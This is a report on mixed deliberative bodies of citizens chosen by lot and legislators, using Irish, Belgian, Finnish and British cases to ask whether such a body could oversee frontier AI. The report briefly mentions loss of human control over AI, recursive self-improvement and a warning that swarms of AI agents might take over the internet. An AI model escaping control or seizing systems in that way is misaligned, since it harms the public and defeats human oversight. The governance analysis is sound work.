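# Mixed bodies of citizens and legislators as a way to oversee frontier AI

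## What is a mixed body of citizens and legislators, and why consider one for frontier AI?

A mixed body is a deliberative body whose members include both citizens chosen by lot and elected legislators. The members hear the same evidence, discuss it in the same room and make joint recommendations, usually to a parliament or government. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which sat from 2012 to 2014, was the first national one. The regional parliaments of Brussels and Wallonia later wrote a version into their rules.

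A mixed body is worth considering for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because a handful of companies make most of the decisions about these systems. In 2026, some of those companies said publicly that governments should take over some of these decisions.

### Mini-publics, assemblies and committees

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Selection by lot is called sortition, and it is usually adjusted so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Without this adjustment, a group of a few dozen could easily include too few young people or too few people without a degree, both by chance and because people who accept the invitation differ from those who don't. Organisers may therefore draw twice. According to the *Rapport final du comité d'accompagnement*,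 the Walloon parliament wrote to 3,000 people picked purely at random and then held a second draw to get a varied panel.

A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, usually of 50 to 150 people, that meets over several days or weekends. British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands held well-known ones on electoral reform in the 2000s. The organisers of all three excluded politicians from membership and did not invite them to speak, according to *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019), a study of the Irish Convention. For the Convention, the Irish government copied much of this design but seated 33 politicians with 66 citizens, under an independent chair. The Brussels parliaments give citizens a larger share, seating 45 of them with 15 legislators in what they call a deliberative committee, as described in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Les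 commissions délibératives* (2023).

An ordinary parliamentary committee contains only legislators, who remain loyal to their parties and can vote on the committee's reports in their own chamber. Members of a citizen-only assembly are free of those party loyalties but have no vote in any chamber. A mixed body falls between the two, and its voting rules determine which it more closely resembles. The Irish Convention voted by secret ballot, so party managers could not check how their members had voted. In Brussels, citizens vote in secret and their vote is advisory, while only the legislators' votes have formal effect, according to a note from the Parlement francophone bruxellois (2023). When the Irish government announced its plan, the columnist Noel Whelan mocked it as "one part Oireachtas committee and two parts focus group" (the Oireachtas is the Irish parliament), which correctly described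 the ratio of one legislator to two citizens.

### The case for mixing, and the worry

Citizens chosen by lot don't have to win re-election or obey a party whip, which should make it easier for them to take up questions whose answers will annoy some people. *Can ordinary people solve problems that MPs can't?* (University of Auckland, 2026) argues that complex problems usually call for unpalatable decisions, and that a random group of ordinary people may be able to work through them.

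Citizens have no means of ensuring that their conclusions are acted on. In British Columbia and Ontario, the assemblies' proposals went to referendums in which none of the major parties campaigned. The campaigns struggled to interest voters, and neither reform was adopted. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the parties were able to defeat awkward proposals by ignoring them. Critics also cited the absence of politicians as a reason to doubt the assemblies' judgment. Including legislators is meant to address both problems. They know how a proposal will fare in practice, and those who have spent weekends working on it have some reason to defend it in parliament. Several of the Irish Convention's recommendations were adopted, most famously the one on same-sex marriage, which voters approved in a 2015 referendum.

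That record is weaker evidence for mixing than it looks. Ireland's next assembly, which ran from 2016 to 2018, had no politicians in it. It recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in May 2018. Farrell and colleagues suspect that politicians stayed out because the subject was politically toxic. So a government can act on a citizen-only assembly's advice when it wants to, and legislators may prefer to stay out when a question is politically risky enough. At most, including legislators makes it more likely that someone in power will take the result seriously.

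A mixed body risks letting the legislators steer the citizens. Legislators speak in public for a living, know procedure, and already have positions on many subjects. During a 2013 debate in the Irish parliament, the legislator Stephen Donnelly cited a warning from the Harvard political scientist Archon Fung that powerful participants may prevent discussion of issues that threaten their interests. Legislators can also influence the outcome without dominating the discussion. The political theorist Stuart White has pointed out that including a dominant group can shift the outcome towards something that group finds easier to support. Australia's 1998 constitutional convention is an early example of a related risk. It combined politicians with ordinary citizens who had not been selected by lot, and it chose to follow normal parliamentary practice.

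Designers of mixed bodies have tried from the start to keep legislators from dominating the discussion. Brussels chose a ratio of three citizens to every legislator to offset the legislators' experience of speaking in the chamber, according to OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy. The Irish Convention put a trained facilitator at every table. Tests in Ireland and Britain have produced different results on whether such measures are enough.

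### What overseeing frontier AI involves

Frontier AI is a narrow category, and the systems in it change from year to year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. The paper is a line-by-line analysis of a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published under the same title in June 2026. The plan concentrates on a few severe dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI systems; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan notes that the field has no accepted way to measure how close a system is to loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

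Overseeing such systems mainly means making a few recurring decisions. One is where to set risk thresholds, the levels of danger or capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. This involves measuring what a model can do, which is technical, and judging how much danger people should have to live with, and for what benefit. OpenAI's plan attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term, so someone still has to make that judgment.

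Somebody also has to decide which tests a model must go through and who can refuse permission to train or release it. The leading companies disagree about this. OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, but CAISI could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system closer to aviation safety regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Engineering knowledge alone will not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have the power to refuse.

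Anyone designing a pause must decide what would trigger it and what would have to stop. *Coordinated pausing*, an early proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats slowing down as a matter of degree. A government could require companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to serving customers and another share to safety research, which would leave less for building stronger models. If the share for customers rose to 100 per cent, the rule would be a pause in effect.

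Another issue is how much access to give independent evaluators, organisations outside an AI company that test its models or inspect its safety practices. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can say little about how the company behaved while building it. In September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged much wider, "employee-like" access. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's plan would give evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. How much evaluators may publish, and who picks them, matters as much as this access.

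Finally, when an AI system has done something it should not have done, somebody has to review the incident and establish what happened. An individual legislator can do little here, because a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand anything over. For example, on August 10, 2026, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company answered two weeks later, but Casar (2026) replied that it had not released the logs requested and had not fully answered most of the questions.

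### Who decides in late 2026

Companies make most of these decisions under safety frameworks they write themselves. Evaluators can look inside the companies, but the companies hire them and set the thresholds they use, as Landemore and Tang (2026) point out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Government institutes, chiefly CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, work with developers on a largely voluntary basis. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws, but Congress has enacted little on the subject.

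This arrangement is still unsettled. On September 3, 2026, five state legislators who had led the work on those three laws, which are among the strictest in the country, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies they regulate to negotiate a shared framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. They argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation.

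Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Some people saw the call as self-interested, and the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

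President Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. On September 29 he brought their leaders together to sign a voluntary accord, which the White House called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves the audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

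Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials settled all this in private meetings. The same criticism applies to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. It is modelled on the US securities industry's self-regulator, which answers to a government commission, but the new body would answer to nobody outside the AI industry. Austin also cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63 per cent wanted a pause to put safeguards in place, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

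The public has had an indirect part in this, since voters elected the president who signed the accord and the state legislators who passed the laws. But nobody has asked the public how much risk it will accept, and the people who set the thresholds do not answer to voters. The companies do not dispute that the public should have a say. OpenAI's plan states that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, and Amodei said much the same in a November reply quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026). Lovely answers that nobody voted for building such systems in the first place.

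### Where a mixed body might fit

Polls show that people want caution, but they indicate only broadly which rules people would choose or who should make them (Frazier, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, 2026). A mini-public can give a more specific answer because its members spend days on the evidence first. A parliamentary committee could also study the question, with the authority of an elected chamber behind it. UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that mandate but warns that AI's speed and scale are testing the capacity of every governing institution. A mixed body is attractive because it might combine citizens' considered judgment with legislators' ability to act on it.

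There is a serious argument for keeping citizens and legislators apart. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both national governments and AI companies, because rival states would not trust an overseer tied to one of them. A mixed body gives up that independence to gain a connection to one parliament. It could influence that country's laws, but it could not by itself reassure China about the United States, or the reverse.

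Mixed bodies can also be slow. The Irish Convention took 14 months to cover its topics, longer than the period in which Amodei expected AI agents to become able to seize the internet. A body that slow cannot manage an emergency, but it could settle questions that should be answered before one comes. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are best suited to this kind of work, above all to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept.

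As of early December 2026, no parliament or government appears to have given a mixed body the task of overseeing frontier AI. The nearest precedents had different members or a different subject. In 2024, the Belgian foreign ministry coordinated a citizens' panel on AI during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that in Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. Deciding when a company may train or release a frontier model is a very different subject.

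## How do existing mixed bodies work, from selection to final vote?

A mixed body on frontier AI would have to borrow its procedure from bodies that have dealt with other subjects. Three well-documented models are Ireland's Constitutional Convention, the Brussels deliberative committees and the smaller Walloon version of those committees, which has 30 citizens and 10 legislators.

The Irish government set up the Convention to work through a list of topics once, and required it to cover the first eight in eight meetings. In Belgium, by contrast, the Brussels parliament can call a deliberative committee whenever it finds one useful, except in the nine months before an election, under article 25/1, which it added to its rules in December 2019. Each committee takes one subject. The plan for the first, on 5G mobile networks, allowed four full working days.

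### Drawing the citizens

In Ireland, a market research company recruited the citizens. It was asked to find 66 people who roughly matched the population in sex, age, region, education and socio-economic status, and Farrell and colleagues judge that it broadly succeeded.

The Brussels parliament writes to 10,000 residents aged 16 or over, chosen at random from official registers, who have 30 days to reply. A second draw among those who accept fills the 45 seats by gender, age, official language, district and level of education. The rules exclude holders of political office and anyone with an obvious conflict of interest. Foreign residents are eligible, so the panel can include people who have no vote in regional elections. Vrydagh, Bottin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Les commissions délibératives entre parlementaires et citoyens tirés au sort* that it is odd to let people represent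 a population when they may not help choose its representatives, though Belgium already does something similar in its popular consultations.

The evaluators' report on Wallonia's first draw, *Rapport et recommandations du Comité d'accompagnement suite la première commission délibérative* (Derenne, Grandjean and colleagues, 2024), found that 375 of the 3,000 people invited accepted. This 12.5 per cent acceptance rate was above the 5 to 10 per cent usual in similar exercises. For the second draw, the organisers turned population shares into seats as follows.

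| Category | Share of adult population (%) | Seats out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.63 | 15 |
| Men | 48.37 | 15 |
| Aged 18–35 | 27.92 | 8 |
| Aged 36–55 | 32.76 | 10 |
| Aged 56 and over | 39.32 | 12 |
| Liège | 30.37 | 9 |
| Namur | 13.71 | 4 |
| Walloon Brabant | 11.20 | 4 |
| Hainaut | 36.86 | 11 |
| Luxembourg (the Belgian province) | 7.86 | 2 |
| Primary education | 38.00 | 11 |
| Secondary education | 25.00 | 8 |
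| Higher education | 37.00 | 11 |

Each member counts toward one quota each for sex, age, province and education. A category's quota is its population share multiplied by 30, then rounded. Ordinary rounding would have filled only 29 seats by province. Walloon Brabant's share came to 3.36 seats and Luxembourg's to 2.36, and Walloon Brabant got the remaining seat.

The four criteria (two sexes, three age groups, five provinces and three levels of education) produce 90 possible profiles, such as a woman under 36 from Hainaut with a secondary diploma. The organisers looked for sets of 30 profiles that met the quotas and picked one set at random. They then drew one member and one reserve for each profile in the set.

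The rule on reserves excluded some of the people the quotas are supposed to help. It required every reserve to have exactly the same profile as the member they might replace. Of the 350 volunteers who had supplied complete information, 14 had a profile that no one else shared, so they had no possible reserve and could not be drawn. They came from groups that rarely volunteer. Several reserves also dropped out when the organisers called on them, which forced further draws with looser criteria. Derenne and colleagues recommend treating every volunteer who misses out on a seat as a reserve and choosing the closest match when a seat falls vacant.

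Finer quotas also need many more volunteers. Some committee members suggested adding occupation as a fifth criterion. With five categories, such as student, employee, self-employed, jobseeker and retired, there would be 450 profiles, more than the number of usable volunteers. The evaluators would accept a fifth criterion only if many more people volunteered, and they recommend sending more than 3,000 letters in any case.

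### What a small group leaves out

Quotas that guarantee seats for women or for people from Namur do not ensure that every opinion is represented. If 5 per cent of the population holds a certain view, the chance that a simple random draw of *n* citizens includes nobody who holds it is 0.95 to the power *n*. That chance is about 10 per cent for the 45 citizens of a Brussels committee, about 21 per cent for the 30 in Wallonia and about 3 per cent for the 66 in Ireland.

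A group of 30 has about a 55 per cent chance of including at most one person who holds the view. If there is one, that person can sit at only one table at a time, so most members could spend a day in discussion without hearing the view from anyone who believes it. A group needs 59 citizens to bring the chance that nobody holds the view below 5 per cent.

Real draws differ from this simple case in two ways. When an opinion is linked to age, education or another quota criterion, quotas secure seats for the people most likely to hold it. Self-selection, however, can leave some opinions underrepresented. According to the Brussels parliaments' handbook for deliberative committees, adopted in July 2020, some people refuse to take part because they are sure nobody will listen to them. Distrust of politicians may therefore be rarer on the panel than among the public, however large the panel is.

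The handbook allows a partial remedy. A support committee of participation specialists, subject experts and parliamentary staff oversees each draw and may add criteria such as party preference, whether people vote, or whether they use a particular service. The same method could reserve seats for people with a particular attitude to the subject. But the organisers would have to know beforehand which attitudes matter, and they could be accused of arranging the result.

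### Choosing the legislators, and keeping them

Irish parties chose which of their politicians took part. Fine Gael asked for volunteers and its whip, who manages the party's votes, selected from among them, while Labour's parliamentary party held a vote. Volunteers are likely to be keen, but some may join to push the result in a direction they favour. Of the 33 politicians, 29 came from the Irish parliament, in proportion to each party's seats, and four came from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The chair, Tom Arnold, came from outside politics and had run a charity.

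In Brussels, Article 25/1 gives the legislators' seats to the members of the standing committee responsible for the subject, rather than to volunteers, and that committee's usual chair presides. Parties with no seat on the standing committee may send an observer. For the 5G deliberation, the legislators were the 15 members of the environment and energy committee, and Tristan Roberti of the green party Écolo presided. The same standing committee later receives the report, so its members will have heard the arguments behind it. The drawback is that a party politician presides over the citizens.

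In Wallonia, attendance was a problem. The parliament applied its ordinary rules, which allow legislators to send substitutes, and the legislators attending changed from one session to the next, although several came to every session. The organisers could not replace citizens after the first session had begun. Two of the 30 citizens missed that session and their seats stayed empty, but 27 of the other 28 stayed for the whole process.

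The citizens noticed the difference, which mattered because the group's thinking developed from session to session. Those who had followed every session found it easier to understand why a recommendation took the form it did. A substitute who joins late can still vote on the text, and in the Belgian system the legislators' votes decide the outcome.

Derenne and colleagues propose attaching each deliberative committee to one standing committee and choosing ten legislators from that committee's full members and substitutes. The same ten would serve from start to finish, with the dates announced well in advance. Derenne and colleagues also advise against meeting on Sundays, which suited the citizens but clashed with the legislators' other activities. The fixed list is the important part, because article 25/1 lets a substitute attend when a full member from the same party is absent, even though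 Brussels already ties its deliberative committees to standing committees. The article lets the organisers replace a citizen who leaves midway only if that citizen has taken up a political office that the rules exclude.

### Preparation and small tables

Before a Brussels committee starts work, citizens and legislators attend an information session about the process and receive a written briefing on the subject. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Deliberative Committees* (2023) reports that legislators are also offered training in active listening, developing ideas together and respecting others' opinions. Citizens who want extra help can attend a preparatory session outside the parliament's buildings before each meeting. Citizens received €73 a day in 2023, with free childcare, and people who speak neither French nor Dutch well may bring a relative to interpret. The Walloon citizens swore an oath at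 the start and received €250 before tax plus travel costs.

Article 25/1 then sets out three stages. The first is a public information stage for everyone, and the second consists of closed discussions in small groups of citizens and legislators. In the third, which is also public, the committee presents its proposed recommendations and votes on them. At least 30 citizens must be present for work to begin. Each committee otherwise decides its own timetable and methods, based on a proposal from its chair and the support committee.

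The small groups usually have seven or eight members and a facilitator, who makes sure everyone gets a chance to speak. With three citizens for every legislator, a group of eight would have six citizens and two legislators. The organisers change the groups each day so that members meet as many others as possible. At the end of each day, the chair, a facilitator, a parliamentary official and two citizens chosen by lot review how the meeting went, and they can change the plan for the next one.

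The Irish tables also had eight members, and the organisers changed the groups from one meeting to the next. With one politician for every two citizens, each table would have had two or three politicians. The government's resolution did not specify how the Convention should work, so its members could have chosen ordinary parliamentary debate instead. They agreed their rules at the first meeting, and Arnold repeatedly reminded them of the principles behind those rules, including "equality of voice".

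Both Ireland and Brussels kept the table discussions private and the plenary sessions open. In Brussels, two-thirds of the members present can vote to open the table discussions, after consulting the citizens. Wallonia let journalists into the room during deliberations. Some interviewed people there or interrupted the discussion, and some participants disliked being filmed and recorded. The evaluators suggest a press briefing after each session instead. Wallonia's groups were also larger, at about ten members each, and the evaluators thought their facilitators should have been more active. This was difficult partly because the facilitators were also taking the notes.

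Article 25/1 contains no stage before the vote at which citizens deliberate without legislators. The optional preparatory sessions are the closest thing to one. Citizens meet on their own only at the follow-up meeting, six to nine months later, when they compare views on the parliament's response before reporting back to the full meeting. By then they can no longer change the recommendations. A short session for citizens alone before the final drafting would be easy to add, and would let them find out whether others share a doubt they did not want to raise in front of a legislator.

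### Drafting and amendments

Whoever writes the first draft has much influence over what people vote on. In Brussels, the outside contractor that runs the meetings writes it with two citizens drawn by lot from volunteers, with help from parliamentary staff. They work from the small groups' notes and add the reasons for each proposal. No legislator takes part in this drafting, but two legislators and two citizens, all chosen by lot, write the final report. It must list the adopted and rejected proposals, along with the votes, so outsiders can see where citizens and legislators disagreed.

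In Wallonia, members could propose amendments before the last session. Most citizens had never done this, unlike the legislators, who do it as part of their job. The contractor, Dreamocracy, contacted every citizen to explain the procedure, but at the last session members found that some amendments changed only the wording and others changed the substance.

The voting then became confusing. The citizens had to mark all their votes on the amendments on a single ballot paper, so that one count would be enough and nobody could trace an individual's choices. Some people asked for the texts to be read more slowly, and several no longer knew what they were voting on. The members paused and agreed to vote on the amendments first and then on each recommendation as amended. During the count, they also debated whether the legislators should hear the citizens' result before voting, and decided by a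 show of hands that they should.

Derenne and colleagues credit the committee for its improvised debate, because the members settled a procedural problem by deliberating. They want future committees to keep the two separate votes, with a break in between. They also warn against putting several ideas into one proposal, as happened in some of the earlier informal votes, because a member may support one and oppose another. A recommendation on a technical subject could easily do this, for instance by combining a safety threshold with a choice of regulator.

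### Whose vote counts

Under point 13 of article 25/1, the citizens first hold a secret advisory vote on each proposed recommendation. The legislators then vote in public, and a proposal passes if an absolute majority of them supports it. With all 15 legislators present, eight of them can adopt a recommendation that all 45 citizens oppose, or reject one that all 45 support.

The procedure protects citizens by making such a disagreement visible. If an absolute majority of the citizens present votes one way and most legislators vote the other way or abstain, the dissenting and abstaining legislators are asked to explain why. Vrydagh and colleagues describe this as an obligation, but the article says only that legislators are "invited" to give reasons. The Walloon committee also combined a secret vote for citizens with a public one for legislators.

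Belgian constitutional law explains the unequal votes. Écolo's first proposals, from 2016 onwards, were for committees with equal numbers of citizens and legislators. In June 2018 the Council of State, which advises Belgian parliaments on the legality of their proposals, gave a mostly negative opinion on a version for the French-speaking assembly in Brussels. One difficulty was a law requiring parliamentary committees to reflect the strength of the political groups, which leaves no place for members who belong to none. The Council also objected to the name "mixed committee" because it suggested that citizens and legislators had equal standing. The underlying rule is article 33 of the Constitution, which allows only bodies provided for in the Constitution to exercise the nation's powers.

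Écolo joined the Brussels government after the 2019 election, and its legislators and their allies got round these obstacles by amending the parliament's own rules of procedure, which nobody can challenge before the Council of State. They replaced the word "mixed" with "deliberative" and gave the citizens the status of guests invited by a committee of legislators to take part. Vrydagh and colleagues, some of whom had advised the parliaments on the design, compare the citizens to experts called to a hearing. Bertelsmann Stiftung lists, as one possible next step, a constitutional change that would give both groups' votes the same weight.

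In Ireland the whole Convention decided by secret ballot, and the citizens held two-thirds of the seats, so they could have carried a vote without any politician's support. This posed little risk to the government because the Convention stood outside parliament and its conclusions were not binding. Parliament would debate them, and any referendum depended on the government's response. Citizens in the Belgian bodies work more closely with parliament but have less voting power.

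Secrecy also freed the Irish politicians from their whips, whereas party leaders in Brussels can see how their legislators vote. Défi, one of the governing parties, argued unsuccessfully during the negotiations that the legislators' votes should be secret too. A secret vote makes it easier for legislators to change sides after hearing the evidence, while a public vote lets constituents see what their representative did and makes it awkward for a legislator who supported a recommendation to oppose it in parliament a few months later. A body on frontier AI would face the same choice, and AI companies might also want to know how each member voted.

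### Are the Belgian committees still in use?

Brussels had held five deliberative committees by January 2023, on 5G, homelessness, citizens' participation in times of crisis, urban biodiversity and work-linked training. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, October 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, still counted the Brussels and Walloon committees among the European schemes that had achieved some permanence. It placed them in a middle category because they rest on parliamentary rules of procedure. The citizens' dialogue in Belgium's German-speaking community rests on a decree, which is a firmer basis.

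The evidence for 2026 is more limited. In October, *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (King, 2026) reported that the Brussels experiment was continuing amid both enthusiasm and disappointment. It describes a Saturday in late April when a few dozen randomly chosen residents met in the regional parliament to work on proposals about waste. The article calls this a civic assembly, so it is better evidence that the parliament still brings in citizens by lot than that legislators still sit with them. The 2025 study shows that Wallonia's mechanism remained available, but not that a committee has met since the first one.

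In July 2016, Écolo and its Flemish sister party Groen proposed committees of 17 citizens and 17 legislators to Belgium's federal Chamber of Representatives, which rejected them. The eight schemes in the Luxembourg study include several from Belgium's regions and communities but none from its federal parliament. This suggests that mixed committees were not an established practice there, but federal law may now permit them.

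## Do legislators dominate the citizens they sit with?

Politicians tend to talk more than their share in mixed groups, but most of the citizens who sit with them do not feel dominated. The one randomised test, in the Finnish city of Turku, found no sign that councillors affected citizens' final opinions. In a British assembly, however, citizens did feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians.

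The studies disagree partly because researchers measured different things. *When citizens met politicians* (Strandberg, Berg and colleagues, 2021) says domination can mean taking more than a proportionate share of the talk or pulling other people's opinions towards one's own. Researchers also often ask participants whether anyone dominated. The answers need not match either of the other measures, because people may defer to a confident speaker without minding, or resent a talkative one who persuades nobody.

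### Four cases

At the Irish Constitutional Convention, Farrell and colleagues surveyed the members at the start and end of eight weekends and interviewed nine citizens near the end. The note-taker at each table also counted who spoke. The convention is the only one of the four cases with national legislators. It had no citizen-only group for comparison, so it cannot show what the citizens would have concluded by themselves.

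Democracy Matters, an alliance of British university researchers and civil society organisations, set out to make that comparison. In late 2015 it ran two assemblies on English devolution, the transfer of powers from central government to regions and cities. The Sheffield assembly had only citizens, while the Southampton assembly had both citizens and local politicians. Prosser, Flinders and colleagues report in *Pedagogy and Deliberative Democracy* that both assemblies met over two weekends, in groups of six to eight led by postgraduate students whom the organisers had trained.

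Attendance was a problem. Eichler (2016) reports 45 members in each assembly in *Citizens want more say in devolution, report finds*, but the Local Government Association's *Case study* counts only 32 citizens in Sheffield. The organisers in Southampton wanted 15 politicians. Fourteen accepted, but six came to the first session and three to the second (Carson 2021, *Should politicians deliberate alongside citizens?*). Carson points out that no government had commissioned the project or promised to act on its results, which gave politicians less reason to stay. The organisers also did not assign people to the two assemblies at random. With only one assembly of each kind, anything peculiar to Southampton could look like an effect of including politicians.

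The first Finnish case was a bitter dispute over a municipal merger. In 2018 Korsholm, a municipality of about 19,000 people, was negotiating a merger with the neighbouring city of Vasa, which would have turned Korsholm's Swedish-speaking majority into a minority. As part of the official hearings, Strandberg and colleagues organised three events at which 225 participants discussed the merger in 22 small groups, usually with one politician to every three citizens. They transcribed the discussions, which lasted about two hours each, and coded 3,404 speech acts.

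Anyone in Korsholm could come, so the participants were far from typical. *Democratically Sustainable Local Development?* (Strandberg, Backström and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a sample of 117 participants, 75 per cent were men and 52 per cent were 65 or older. They rated the merger 2.87 on a scale from 0 (entirely against) to 10, while residents who answered a general survey rated it 4.87. There were no citizen-only groups, because the municipality had to give every resident the same chance to meet politicians.

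The Turku study, reported in *Can politicians and citizens deliberate together?* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2022), has the strongest design. In May 2020, it brought together 171 citizens, recruited from a random sample, for online group discussions. It randomly assigned 87 of them to ten citizen-only groups and 84 to eleven groups that included politicians. Ten of the mixed groups had two city councillors each, and the other had one. All the groups discussed transport in the city centre, including how far to restrict private cars, while the city council was preparing a master plan for the same area.

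### Who does the talking

In Ireland, the note-takers counted each contribution once, whether it was a word of agreement or a long explanation. Over eight weekends they recorded 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians. These are 61 and 39 per cent of the total, though Farrell and colleagues present the percentages as shares per head. With 66 citizens and 33 politicians, the average was 8.5 contributions per citizen and 10.8 per politician, so politicians spoke about 27 per cent more often.

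This count is a rough guide at best. With 12 or 13 tables, 916 contributions over eight weekends is only about nine per table per weekend, whereas the Korsholm transcripts contain about 155 speech acts per group from two-hour discussions. The Irish note-takers must have recorded only a small part of the talk or counted much larger units of talk as single contributions. Their ticks also don't show how long anyone spoke. If some politicians missed a weekend, those who attended contributed more than the average suggests.

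In the Convention's public sessions, politicians generally spoke first. Farrell and colleagues give this less weight than the table discussions, where most of the deliberation took place. But the first speakers can influence what everyone else responds to, and a chair could easily call on citizens first.

In Korsholm, politicians took more than their share of both speech acts and words, partly because citizens kept asking them questions. A citizen who asks what would happen to the local school and gets a three-minute answer has not been silenced and may have got what they wanted. But whoever answers also chooses which facts to mention. Strandberg and colleagues warn that an unequal share of the talk can influence the agenda and give some arguments more weight than they deserve. If neutral staff or a written briefing answered factual questions, legislators would spend less of the discussion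 explaining things.

The politicians also argued better by the researchers' measures, giving reasons for their claims and backing them with outside evidence more often than the citizens did. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that the politicians raised the quality of the discussion even though they dominated it. That is plausible, but the scoring system rewards skills that politicians practise in council meetings, and it may undervalue a plain account of how a decision would affect someone's life. The citizens' and politicians' own ratings hardly differed. The only significant difference was that citizens were more likely to say that new facts had come up.

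Men made up over 70 per cent of the participants in Korsholm, and earlier research suggested they would dominate as well, but they did not speak more than their share. Everyone had the same facilitators and rules, but these may have restrained talkative men more than politicians, because it is easier to ask a man who keeps interrupting to wait his turn than to interrupt a councillor who is answering a citizen's question. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that agreement also helped balance participation between men and women, since most participants opposed the merger and women in a minority tend to take a more equal part in groups that agree.

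### Whether citizens feel dominated

Irish members gave 403 answers to the statement that some participants tended to dominate the discussion. Citizens agreed in 14 per cent of their answers and disagreed in 71 per cent, while politicians agreed in 9 per cent of theirs. The same person could answer at several weekends, so these are percentages of answers rather than people. Between 57 and 75 per cent of members responded. The statement did not mention politicians, so a citizen who agreed might have been thinking of another citizen.

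Agreement varied with the subject. It reached 15 and 16 per cent on the two weekends about the electoral system and 20 per cent on the weekend about parliamentary reform. On the other weekends for which figures are available, it was between 6 and 12 per cent. The weekends averaged fewer than 60 answers each, so the gap between the highest and lowest figures is only about eight people. But in interviews, citizens also recalled politicians being more prominent when the subject was electoral or parliamentary reform.

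Most of the nine citizens interviewed spoke well of the politicians. One said, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up." Another had opposed having politicians in the Convention but came to find them helpful. Several valued them because they could tell the others at the table whether an idea was realistic.

A few citizens noticed politicians exerting influence in subtler ways, such as guiding the note-taker on how to summarise the discussion. A count of speaking turns would miss this. The influence would matter more in Brussels, where the first draft of the recommendations is based on these kinds of notes. Facilitators could prevent it by reading the summary aloud and asking the citizens to correct it before anyone else does.

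In Britain, citizens in the Southampton assembly were more likely than those in Sheffield to feel that some members dominated. When researchers asked further, the citizens mostly named politicians. *Democracy Matters*, the organisers' own report (Flinders, Ghose and colleagues, 2016, quoted by Farrell and colleagues), concluded that including politicians lowers the quality of deliberation, at least in the short term. The finding is striking because so few politicians came. If about half of the project's twelve small groups were in Southampton, there was roughly one politician per table at first and one for every two tables later.

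The Finnish participants reported no such problem. In Korsholm, citizens and politicians gave similar ratings of how equal the discussion had been, although the transcripts show it was unequal. In Turku, citizens in the mixed groups found their discussions as inclusive as citizens in the other groups did. Seventy-seven per cent of the citizens in the mixed groups agreed that the councillors had helped them understand the topic (Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, 2025, *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*).

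The 77 per cent figure reflects well on the councillors' manners and knowledge, but it also shows that citizens relied on them. If a councillor explains a traffic scheme badly or one-sidedly, a grateful listener may not notice. Carson expects most citizens to defer to politicians and sometimes give up their own views. People who defer willingly will not complain of domination, so low numbers on this question do not rule out influence.

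### Whether legislators change the result

Turku provides the best evidence on whether councillors influence citizens' opinions because, apart from the councillors' presence, the mixed and citizen-only groups differed only by chance. Citizens' views on transport changed during the event, but Grönlund and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of group. In an earlier report on the same event, they found no difference in learning either.

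With about 85 citizens on each side, the study could have missed a small effect. The two councillors in a group came from different parties, so they could also have pulled citizens in opposite directions, which averages could hide. The result is therefore more reassuring about politicians as a class steering citizens than about a single persuasive councillor swaying a group. Grönlund and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups in which politicians are a clear minority.

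Farrell and colleagues think politicians did affect the Irish Convention's position on electoral reform. Most Irish politicians oppose changing the system that elected them. Among those who answered the survey before that part of the deliberations, four of the seven politicians and seven of the 24 citizens opposed change. Five of the 20 people who had favoured change then turned against it, and two of the 11 opponents moved the other way.

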